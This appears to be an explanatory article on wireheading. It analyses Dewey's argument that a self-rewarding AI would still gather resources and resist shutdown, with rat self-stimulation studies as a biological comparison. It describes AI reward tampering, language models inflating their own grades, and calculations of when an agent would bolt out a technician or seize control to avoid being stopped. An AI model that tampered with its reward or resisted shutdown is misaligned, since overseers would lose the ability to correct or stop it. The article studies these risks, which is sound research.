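# Self-rewarding AI agents: whether a machine that wants only its own reward would still seek resources and resist being stopped

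## What it means for a machine to reward itself

A self-rewarding machine is an AI system that has gained control of the signal meant to measure its performance and gives itself a high score whatever happens in the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program shapes its behavior around numerical rewards. Researchers have discussed it since the early 2000s, usually under the name wireheading, and they disagree about what a very capable machine would do once it controlled its own reward. A popular view is that it would sit idle, like an addict with an endless supply. In a 2011 conference paper, "Learning What to Value," Daniel Dewey argued that it would instead keep gathering resources so that nothing could interrupt its reward.

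### The loop

A robot that cleans the floors of an office building can serve as an example. At each step, it chooses an action, such as driving forward or running its vacuum, and then receives an observation (a camera image) and a reward (a number). To produce the reward, a sensor in the intake measures the dust going past, and a short program converts the reading into a number between 0 and 1 and adds it to a counter in the robot's memory. The robot then chooses its next action based on the images and rewards it has received so far.

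In the theory, a reinforcement learning agent picks whichever action has the highest expected total reward. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $m$ is the last step the agent counts, then at step $t$ it picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m \mid \text{history so far},\ a\,\right]$$

on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way afterwards. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen, with likelier futures counting for more.

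Suppose the robot's battery will last another 100 steps, and vacuuming earns 0.5 a step. Carrying on brings in 50, after which the robot is dead in a corridor. Driving to the charger takes 20 steps that earn nothing, but it buys 400 steps of vacuuming, worth 200. So the robot goes to charge, though nobody ever rewarded it for charging. When people say that such an agent wants reward, this ranking of actions is all they need to mean. (Whether the systems that companies now train with rewards choose in this way is a separate and contested matter.)

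### Task, signal and device

The task is to give the building's owner clean floors, but the formula contains only the reward signal, which is a string of numbers. Those numbers come from a physical device made up of a sensor, a program and a few bytes of memory, all inside a machine that can move about and handle things.

This leaves the robot two ways to collect reward without cleaning. It could tip out its dust bag and vacuum up the same dust again, in which case the sensor works perfectly but measures the wrong thing. Or it could open its own casing and write a 1 into memory at every step. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) calls tricks like the first "farming" and reserves "wireheading" for tampering with the reward channel itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) draws a similar distinction because the two problems need different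 fixes. A better-designed reward fixes the dust-bag trick, but it doesn't help against an agent that can overwrite the result, so the agent has to be kept from gaining control of its reward signal.

Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. People use it loosely. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) applies it to a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the cleaning fluid it uses and pours the fluid down the sink, which by Metoyer's standard is farming rather than wireheading.

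Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, get the distinction into one line of notation. A judge looks at the world and issues a true score $\check{r}$. In their example a chess judge gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent never sees this score. It sees

$$r = d(\check{r})$$

where $d$ stands for whatever has happened to the score on its way to the agent. While the cleaning robot leaves its hardware alone, $d(\check{r}) = \check{r}$. Once it has rigged the sensor to report 1 always, $d(\check{r}) = 1$ for every $\check{r}$, and the floors have dropped out of the equation. The rigging need not involve a screwdriver. Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design an update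 of its own, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

Africa and Ting prove that, under certain conditions, a reward maximizer must take the opportunity to tamper with its reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, tampering gives 1 every time, and honest work gives at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is also less than 1. Tampering forever is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. One step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so tampering is better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If the robot gets at most 0.6 per step from cleaning, it gives up at least 0.4 with each step it cleans.

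The proof is short and I see nothing wrong with it, but it assumes that the tampering action is available in every state, so nobody can ever remove it. This assumption will matter a good deal later.

The same choice appears in *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of idealized agents. It includes a small grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on this tile can replace all its later rewards with the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$, which is more than it could ever earn by playing by the rules.

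Small language models drift the same way when their training allows it. Africa and Ting had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B grade their own answers to questions, and used the grades as the reward. On a summarization task, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward instead, quality reached about 0.20. But part of the inflation was overconfidence, since self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and still by about 0.55 when they didn't.

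### A machine that outgrows its locks

An engineer can put the reward counter behind a lock, but Dewey's argument concerns an agent capable enough to defeat locks. The usual account of how such an agent might arise is the intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Human engineers would soon have to protect the reward counter from a machine much cleverer than they are.

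Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because an improved version threatens the original much as a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. This is a real objection to Good's story, but it weakens Dewey's argument less, because that argument requires an agent strong enough to seize its reward and depends little on how the agent became that strong.

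What else would a strong agent do? Dewey drew here on Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was then working on self-improving systems. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such systems converge on the behavior of the rational agent in economics textbooks, and that four "drives" follow for almost any goal:

- Efficiency: getting more out of the same resources, for instance through better algorithms.
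- Self-preservation: a chess program that someone has switched off wins no games, so futures in which it is off score badly by its own measure.
- Acquisition: gathering more resources.
- Creativity: finding new ways to reach the goal.

These are instrumental goals, things an agent pursues only because they help with something else. The cleaning robot's trip to the charger was a small example. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He remarks that a chess machine with a long enough time horizon would want to build a spaceship, since most of the resources are in space. Barriers would not hold such an agent for long either. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes them as more "problems to solve". For example, an agent that cannot bring itself to edit its own code might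 build a proxy to do it.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The reasoning behind them covers agents that can achieve their goals better with more resources. A robot whose counter already reads the maximum looks like an exception, because it has no apparent use for more resources.

### The view that a self-rewarder would be harmless

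In Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, a dull machine does as it is told, while a clever one first considers whether it would be easier to get out of the task. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes the passage alongside the best-known modern version of the joke, a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. Bach's "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of a Coen brothers film, is an informal claim that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The post presents it as a tongue-in-cheek answer to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the Earth and then space into paperclip factories.

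*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post, asks why a superintelligent agent would not just increment the reward number itself, and expects it to "brick" itself, meaning that it would stop responding and lose interest in doing anything else. The post argues that safeguards would only delay this, since a smarter agent gets past them more easily. A contributor to *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, thought a machine that could edit its own motivations "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports the opinion that a machine that can counterfeit its own reward will do nothing useful for anyone, so nobody has a reason to pay for one.

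A related view is that the trouble ends earlier, before the machine becomes very intelligent. In *Learning What to Value*, a newsgroup thread that Tim Tyler opened in 2011, Curt Welch described an arms race between growing intelligence and the workarounds that keep it from wireheading, in which intelligence stops growing if the workarounds run out. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly suggests in a note that a reinforcement learner that hijacks its reward may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. That may well be true of some designs, but the argument does not apply to an agent that models itself.

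*The Lebowski Theorem*, a LessWrong post written to state the case charitably without endorsing it, defends the view that such a machine would be harmless. It argues that for any plan that ends in catastrophe, one can think of a way to tamper with the reward that is quicker and more likely to work. A machine rewarded for seeing smiling faces could feed its camera a picture of one instead of converting the solar system into them. The post also has a fair reply to people who expect an advanced AI to see that tampering "shouldn't count". Those same people tend to think it very hard to write human intentions into a machine. It would be odd if "win at chess" could be specified precisely enough to rule out every shortcut, while "do no harm" could not be specified at all.

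Still, the words "bother" and "harder" imply that the agent prefers to avoid effort, and a commenter under the post asked whether we are assuming a lazy AI. The formula has no term for effort. Hard work counts against a plan only if it lowers the expected total reward, so the agent would choose a plan that takes enormous effort over an easier one with a slightly lower expected total.

A better reason for the view is that the reward saturates. Once the counter receives a 1 at every step, a cleaner floor can't increase the reward, so the robot loses its only reason to clean. This seems right as far as the task is concerned.

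Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, is one precedent. It made discoveries by changing its own rules. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it on overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had come to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

Metoyer's experiment is a far more careful test. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, they had three "needs" that built up over time, and relieving a need gave them a reward equal to the drop in the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so relief could add at most $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ to the reward in an episode. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action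 and in 2 of 80 with it.

This experiment only superficially resembles the Lebowski theorem, because the agents that gave up on the task were failing to maximize their reward. Metoyer calculates that the best policy in that world is to press the reset once or twice and then finish the task, but the agents ended up acting almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to make them do the task again in every run. Neither Eurisko nor these agents had to plan for anyone who might take the easy option away. Both cases are evidence that a learning program can stall when it finds an easy source of reward, but they don't show what an agent that does maximize its expected total reward would do.

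The harmless view combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first, which Dewey agreed with, is that a capable reward maximizer will take its reward directly if it can. The second is that it will then do nothing else, which requires the machine to be indifferent to everything that happens after its reward counter is full.

The counter for the robot in the corridor now receives a 1 at every step, so the robot has no reason left to clean. But it still runs the same formula, which adds up reward through step $m$. The counter needs a working battery, and a technician is coming on Monday to find out why the floors are dirty. The remaining question is what the robot does on the next step.

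## Dewey's argument, step by step

Dewey's account of what the robot does next takes up one footnote in a six-page paper. Dewey presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at the human level and beyond) in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. Most of the paper is about what engineers should build instead of a reward maximizer. The footnote addresses the idea that they needn't worry about that question because a machine that rewards itself might merely be useless.

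### A machine that can break

In the standard picture, an agent and its environment interact only by exchanging actions and observations. The agent is just an *agent function*, a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, so it cannot be shut down.

Dewey adds the notion of an *agent implementation*, a physical structure that computes an agent function only while the environment does not interfere with it. The cleaning robot's circuit boards are an implementation. If a forklift runs over them, the function still exists as mathematics, but the boards no longer compute it. If the technician loads new software on Monday, the boards keep working but compute a different function.

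This idea looks like a response to a complaint. Dewey's model of a reward maximizer is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes expected reward with unlimited computing power. AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, much as a chess player sits outside the board. Dewey circulated a draft in the spring of 2011, and one reader objected that such an agent does not understand that it lives inside the world, so it might wreck its own hardware while digging for materials. A later version of the paper included agent implementations. The change matters for the footnote because an agent can protect itself only if its picture of the world includes a machine that somebody could damage.

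### Formula (1)

Dewey gives a simplified version of AIXI's rule, adapted to agent implementations. At step $k$, the agent takes the action

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $y_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $x_k$ is the observation that comes back.
- $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. It is a number contained in $x_k$, so it reaches the agent from outside, as part of what the agent perceives.
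- $m$ is the last step of the agent's life.
- $yx_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$: every earlier action and observation, in order. $yx_{\le m}$ is a whole life, from the first step to the last.
- $P(\dots \mid \dots)$ is the probability of that whole life, given the history so far and the action under consideration.
- $\sum$ adds up over every way the rest of the life could go, starting with the next observation and continuing through each later action and observation.
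- $\arg\max$ picks the action for which this sum is largest.

This is the rule from the robot's trip to the charger, with the averaging written out.

$P$ covers the agent's own later actions. Hutter's original version assumes that the agent will choose each later action in the best way, but Dewey's agent predicts its later actions as it predicts everything else. It can therefore foresee that after the technician's visit, the machine in the corridor may be running different software and doing something else. An agent that assumed it would always choose the best action would miss this danger.

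The sum also starts at $r_k$, so it leaves out past rewards. A robot that has already collected a million points faces the same decision as one that has collected none, if their prospects are the same. The points it already has do not reduce its incentive to collect more.

For the rigged robot, every reward in the formula is 1 as long as the machine runs and the rigging holds, and 0 afterwards. The sum in the brackets is then the number of steps with a reward of 1. The robot picks whichever action makes the expected number of such steps largest, and the technician could make that number much smaller.

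The formula does not settle what reward to enter for the steps after a machine is destroyed, because a destroyed machine observes nothing. Zero is the natural choice, and if rewards run from 0 to 1, it makes destruction the worst possible outcome. If the best available reward were negative, zero would be an improvement and the agent would have a reason to get itself destroyed. The footnote therefore depends on the unstated assumption that rewarding oneself is better than being off. That is reasonable for an agent that can write any number it likes, but it depends on the reward scale and isn't true of machines in general.

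The paper also leaves $P$ unspecified, as the reader who complained about the draft pointed out. The formula alone therefore does not guarantee that the agent would work out that it runs on a computer that can be unplugged. An agent far cleverer than any human presumably would, but that is an assumption about $P$.

### From an appendix to a footnote

In footnote 2, Dewey discusses a comparison others had made between an agent that rewards itself and a person who stimulates their own pleasure center, for instance with drugs. He calls the comparison imperfect because pleasure satiates humans and reduces their activity, whereas an agent that follows formula (1) and hacks its rewards "will not stop acting to maximize expected future rewards." It will keep maintaining itself by acquiring free energy, space, time and freedom from interference, so that nothing can stop it from rewarding itself.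 He concludes that an ultraintelligent self-rewarder could greatly harm human interests.

That is the whole argument, apart from a reference to Omohundro for the list of resources.

The subject had taken up more room in April 2011. The draft had an Appendix B with the title "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly." Curt Welch was scathing about most of the draft in Tyler's newsgroup thread, but he agreed with this appendix, which he took to argue that reward maximizers succumb to wireheading if they become too intelligent. His summary does not mention resources. A sentence from the draft, which Tyler quoted in the thread, credits the appendix with showing a "characteristic behavior pattern" that reward maximizers share. Dewey gave his own short version in an online exchange that spring: a reward maximizer cares about what its rewarder will do tomorrow, so it will predict the rewarder's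 actions and may manipulate them. (He was defending his alternative designs at the time against Welch, Tyler and Bill Hibbard, who doubted that those designs escaped the problem.)

After the conference accepted the paper, Dewey had to cut four pages. The appendix was removed, but its conclusion became more prominent. In the draft's abstract, Dewey had promised to compare several designs based on AIXI. It ended with the mild finding that the conditions for a well-behaved value learner, an agent that treats experience as evidence about what it should want, were "in some ways less demanding" than those for other designs. In the published abstract, Dewey states that AGIs based on reinforcement learning "will often work at cross-purposes to us." The claim that reward maximizers behave badly thus became the reason for the whole paper, and Dewey cut the explanation of how a self-rewarding one would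 behave to a few lines in a footnote.

Dewey said afterwards that his main goal at the conference had been to explain this claim. He thought most people had understood the basic argument, that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly and that researchers needed other frameworks. But almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or solvable, and he did not expect many to start working on it because of him.

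After the conference, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants a survey, and 60 people replied, out of more than 200 registrations. According to Mills's *AGI-11 survey*, about 85% of respondents agreed that AGI would be a net positive for humankind. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, so the lack of urgency can't be mainly due to a belief that it was a century away. But respondents could answer only "true" or "false" to the question about benefit, and someone who expects a good outcome overall can still take Dewey's problem seriously.

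### Six premises

Because the footnote is so short, it leaves several steps for the reader to fill in. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent chooses its actions by formula (1), so it maximizes the reward it expects between now and step $m$.
2. Taking control of its reward does not change how it chooses.
3. Once it has taken control, people, machines or accidents could still switch it off, alter it or cut off its reward.
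4. Free energy, space, time and freedom from interference make this less likely.
5. The agent is able to get them.
6. Its getting them would damage people's interests.

It follows that a self-rewarder could be very harmful to people. The word "could" is Dewey's, and it makes the conclusion easier to defend.

Dewey argues that the agent maximizes future reward because, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents with this goal, whatever the designers hoped to encourage. He supports this with AIXI, which sets the standard for how well any reward maximizer could do. AIXI gives good reason to expect a very capable agent to approximate formula (1), provided that the agent aims to maximize reward.

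Dewey supports his claim that the hack leaves the agent's aim intact with the contrast with human pleasure and with the formula itself. The formula includes rewards but not where they come from. When the robot writes a 1 into its own memory, it changes the value of $r_k$ and leaves the rest of the rule alone. The argument is sound as long as the robot changes only that value. If the robot also overwrote some of its planning code by mistake, as it might, formula (1) would no longer describe it.

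The claim that the agent can still be stopped follows almost directly from the idea of an agent implementation, which is a physical structure that computes the agent's function. The structure stops computing that function when something in the environment, such as a forklift, interferes with it. Nobody is likely to dispute this, although the danger of interference could in principle become very small.

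Dewey relies on Omohundro for the claim that resources are useful and adds no argument of his own. He assumes that the agent can get them because it is ultraintelligent. Without this assumption, formula (1) leads to quite different behavior. If the rigged robot can't keep the technician out, its best plan may be to clean the floors, because then nobody has a reason to send for a technician. It would appear to be doing its job until it found a better way to protect its counter.

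Dewey gives the least support for the premise that the agent would harm people. He doesn't estimate how much energy or space it would take, or compare taking them with easier ways to protect itself, such as hiding or making itself useful. He could have added that people are among the things most likely to switch off a machine that has stopped doing its job, which gives an agent that wants to remove threats a reason to limit what people can do. But that could mean only locking a maintenance hatch, and the footnote doesn't show why the agent would go as far as causing a catastrophe.

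### What each resource does for the agent

Omohundro's chess machine can use extra energy and matter to play more or better chess. A self-rewarder's reward counter stays at 1 even if the agent acquires a second power plant, so extra resources can help it only by making the reward last longer.

Free energy most directly protects the agent's reward. The processor draws current on every step and the memory needs power to hold its contents, so an agent without a supply loses its reward when the battery runs down. Repairs and defense also take energy. Anyone who controls the supply can switch the agent off by cutting it, which gives the agent a reason to seek a supply of its own.

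Space gives the agent somewhere to put solar panels, spare parts and a backup of its memory. If the backup is in a separate building, a fire in one building does not destroy both copies. Occupying the surrounding land also gives the agent more warning of anything that approaches.

Time is the odd item on the list, because $m$ is fixed. The agent cannot add steps after $m$ and has no interest in what happens then, so "time", read strictly, can only mean reaching step $m$. If the agent counts steps by its own processing cycles instead of by clock time, a faster processor would get it through all $m$ steps sooner, with less time for accidents. Such an agent might care more about speed than about lasting for a billion years. Dewey's plain reading of "time" works better for an agent with a longer horizon, or none.

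Dewey adds freedom from interference to Omohundro's list of resources and leaves out matter. The omission seems unimportant, since batteries and walls are made of matter. The addition reflects a condition in his definition of an agent implementation, which computes its function only while the environment does not interfere with it. The other three resources on Dewey's list are largely means of securing this freedom.

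Taken literally, though, the phrase overstates what the agent needs. Under formula (1), the agent has reason to prevent interference that lowers its expected reward and to welcome interference that raises it. A technician who replaces a worn battery and leaves the rigged counter alone is interfering with the robot, but the robot should welcome the repair. A self-rewarder that depended on people for spare parts would have to keep some of them willing and able to supply those parts.

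### Does pleasure bring satiation?

The footnote's only empirical claim is its contrast with humans. People do stop eating when they are full, and some drugs leave them drowsy, but the closest biological parallel to an agent that writes its own reward is an animal that can stimulate its own brain, like the rats in the experiments that gave wireheading its name.

James Olds made the discovery by accident at McGill University in Montreal. He was planning to study a region involved in sleep when he noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received stimulation. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (2024) quotes the psychologist Neal Miller's view that Olds made his greatest discovery because he had the wit to notice and exploit an unexpected result. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then built a box in which a rat could deliver the current to itself. They could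 not verify the exact position of the first rat's electrode. X-rays suggested that it was in or near the septal area, toward the front of the brain, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, compared how often rats pressed the lever with the current on and off. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours of testing. It averaged 742 presses an hour while the lever worked and almost none when the experimenters had disconnected it. The comparison matters because rats also press levers by chance. In a later box with a pedal under its only opening, rats that received no stimulation stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, just by looking out, and then about five times an hour or less. With the current on, rats pressed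 it 200 times or more in the first hour.

These animals did not slow down the way Dewey's contrast would suggest. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure based on a 1956 article by Olds, reports that some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces part of the same article, in which Olds describes a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours, on a runway with food at the end. The rat received stimulation partway along, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

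Recent stimulation can even make a rat more eager for the next burst of current, which is called the priming effect. *Dopamine and Beyond*, another 2022 review, describes the rat's behavior in this state as a mirror image of depression. A depressed patient struggles to find motivation for things that used to be rewarding, while the rat works hard for more stimulation and prefers it to food and water.

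Rats did become satiated in some of this work, depending on where the electrode was. Olds tested for satiation in 1958 by leaving rats with the lever for long periods. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, went on until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes farther forward slowed down after some hours. Hunger can also make the current more rewarding, even though the current does nothing to relieve it. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that at some places in the hypothalamus the current both rewarded rats and made them eat, and that going without food often greatly increased self-stimulation at those places.

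Some of the difference between electricity and food may come from how experimenters deliver them rather than from anything special about the brain's reward system. *A Study of Relations Between Intracranial Self-Stimulation and Operant Behavior* (1967), a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts, reports experiments on this possibility, designed to produce something like satiation in self-stimulating rats and the peculiarities of self-stimulation in rats working for food.

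The human evidence comes from a handful of patients, some of them in experiments that no ethics board would now approve. In the early 1970s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old man as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation. When he controlled the button, the man pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and protested when the staff disconnected him. In an earlier experiment, Heath had given another patient several buttons that stimulated different parts of the brain. The button this man pressed most often did not give him the most pleasure. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing in frustration, trying to recall it. Frequent pressing is therefore poor evidence of pleasure, in rats as well as in people.

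Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a later clinical case in 1986. Surgeons had given a woman an electrode in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

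Dewey's contrast is too strong as a general statement about reward in living things. It fits food, and some electrode sites after several hours, but not the hypothalamus, where animals that directly controlled a reward became more active and stayed that way until they were worn out. This error doesn't weaken his conclusion. He used satiation to explain why the comparison with an addict might mislead people into expecting a passive machine, and if direct stimulation often fails to satiate even animals, there is less reason to expect passivity from a machine. His argument about the machine also doesn't depend on biology, because formula (1) leaves out past rewards. Satiation and priming are both ways in which past rewards change an animal's behavior, so the rats differ from Dewey's agent whether they slow down or speed up.

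The animals provide much less support for the other half of the footnote, about free energy and freedom from interference. They were extremely active, but they spent nearly all of that activity pressing the lever. The woman with the thalamic electrode came closer to Dewey's agent when she worked on the device and demanded its return. But she also tried to have it taken away because she cared about things besides the stimulation, whereas an agent that follows formula (1) has no other goals that would lead it to do the same.

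In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one short session a day in which they could press a lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved. By the standard of formula (1), this was a serious mistake, because starving ended all future stimulation. An agent with many steps left would have eaten first and then gone back to the stimulation lever.

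## When staying in operation is worth the cost

Dewey expects a self-rewarder, unlike the starving rats, to put effort into lasting longer. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives to later steps, how likely someone is to stop it, and how much effort protection takes. Dewey's footnote leaves out these factors and he gives no figures, so the following calculation uses made-up ones.

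### The price of a bolt

As before, the rigged robot receives 1 at every step while it runs and 0 afterwards. The chance at each step that someone stops it for good is the hazard, $h$, and its discount factor is $\gamma$. It collects 1 now. With probability $1-h$ it is still running one step later, when it faces the same prospects again, discounted once. Its expected total $V$ therefore satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma(1-h)V$, which gives

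$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $h = 0.01$, $V$ is about 91. If the robot could cut the hazard to 0.001 by bolting its maintenance hatch from the inside, $V$ would be about 500.

Say that fitting the bolt takes 100 steps, and that the work draws so much current that the program writing the 1s has to stay off. The robot earns nothing in that time, and people can stop it as easily as before. The plan is worth

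$$(0.999 \times 0.99)^{100} \times 500 \approx 166$$

That is more than 91, so the robot fits the bolt. It has only a 37% chance of surviving the work, so it will probably never receive another reward. It would accept a job of up to about 154 steps.

A robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ would leave the hatch alone. The bolt would raise its expected total from about 9.2 to 9.9, but giving up even one step of reward to get it would leave the robot with 8.8.

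Formula (1), Dewey's rule, has no discount factor and counts every step through step $m$ equally. If $N$ steps remain, the expected total is $(1-(1-h)^N)/h$, and the same pattern appears:

| How the robot counts future reward | Total at hazard 0.01 | Total at hazard 0.001 | Most unrewarded steps it would spend on the bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 91 | 500 | 154 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0 |
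| Undiscounted, 1,000 steps left | 100 | 632 | 171 |
| Undiscounted, 10 steps left | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0 |

The discounted and undiscounted rows are similar because a discount factor works much like a horizon. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) puts the effective horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 1,000 steps for the patient robot and 10 for the impatient one. Without discounting, the robot would give up one step for the bolt only if it had at least 17 steps left.

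An agent that follows formula (1) therefore loses its motive to stay in operation as it nears step $m$. An agent that always counts the next 1,000 steps keeps that motive, because it never gets closer to its last step. But *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) shows that such a rolling window can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time and lead to very bad behavior in some environments, whereas a fixed last step keeps them consistent.

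Somebody also has to choose $m$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out AIXI, notes that people usually don't know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long they are willing to run it depends on how good its outputs are. A self-rewarder produces nothing they want. If its designers set $m$ far in the future because they expected useful work, the agent plans for a long run that its owners now have good reason to cut short.

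### What has to be true for protection to pay

In the formula for $V$, the discount factor and the chance of survival appear only as a product. So an agent that ignores danger but discounts by 0.99 a step ranks plans exactly like one that doesn't discount but has a fixed 1% chance of dying at each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence to interpret the discount factor as the chance per step that an episode continues.

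This explains why the impatient robot isn't interested in the bolt. Discounting by 0.9 affects its choices the same way as a 10% hazard that no bolt can reduce, so cutting the real hazard from 1% to 0.1% hardly matters by comparison.

Even an agent with a long horizon may not gain from removing a small risk of shutdown. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) applies the same survival formula to an AI that can seize control from the people who might shut it down. The takeover uses up one step, always succeeds and permanently removes the hazard $h$. If the agent loses nothing but that step, the takeover is worthwhile only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(1+\sqrt{h})$, in a slightly simplified form of Saklakov's expression. At a 1% hazard the threshold is about 0.91. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$, a hazard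 below about one in a million is too small to justify spending even one step to remove it.

Saklakov also calculates how much reward the AI would give up to take over, beyond the one step of reward it would miss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, it would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10% chance, the limit is about 3.7. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 50% chance, it would not take over even if it lost nothing more, because it cares too much about that one step. Saklakov's AI has an ordinary task, and few tasks give the same reward at every step forever, so the assumption of constant reward fits a machine that writes its own reward much better.

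Even without assuming that a takeover always succeeds, the patient robot could have reason to attempt one that would probably fail. Suppose that it could fit the bolt in one unrewarded step, but that people would dismantle it if the attempt failed. It would still try if its chance of success were above about 18%. Its long horizon makes the gamble attractive because it would otherwise face a hazard that would probably end its operation within a few hundred steps.

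A bad bolt that reduces the hazard only from 0.01 to 0.009 is worth at most 8 steps of lost reward, compared with 154 for the good one. These figures don't show how much protection an agent would keep adding if each addition achieved less than the last.

These figures are all calculated as if the robot stops earning while it protects itself, so they usually overstate a self-rewarder's loss. Once it has rigged the counter, it receives a 1 at every step whatever else it is doing, so it can usually fit the bolt on full reward. Even the impatient robot then has a very small reason to fit it. The work is more likely to endanger the robot than to interrupt its reward, because the noise might bring the technician early. If the work doubled the patient robot's hazard for 100 steps but left its reward running, its expected total would be about 102, still better than 91.

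Impatience does not make an agent indifferent to being shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies a theorem by Turner and colleagues to a small example with two rooms and a shutdown state. It finds that, at any discount factor, optimal agents tend to move into one of the rooms rather than shut down. Staying on requires no extra sacrifice in this example. Discounting matters when the agent has to give something up to stay on.

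*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that patience has this effect well beyond agents with a constant reward. Under seemingly innocuous conditions, more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their own shutdown buttons. But patience is also useful. *Universal Intelligence* rejects any fixed effective horizon for a truly general agent, arguing that some task always needs a longer one. Training an agent on short horizons would weaken its motive to protect itself, but would also limit the work it could plan.

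### When being off is better than being on

The calculation assumes that a stopped robot gets a reward of 0, which formula (1) does not specify. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found that the definition of AIXI implicitly includes the same assumption.

AIXI predicts its next percept (an observation together with a reward) by consulting every computable hypothesis about its world, each in the form of a program. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can weed them out. The probabilities of all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

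$$L = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid \text{history},\ a)$$

Here $e$ runs over the possible percepts, $a$ is the action, and $\nu$ is the agent's model of the world. If the percept probabilities add up to 0.99, the estimated hazard is 0.01. Death in this sense means that no percept arrives. The agent then stops acting, because its policy requires a percept to respond to.

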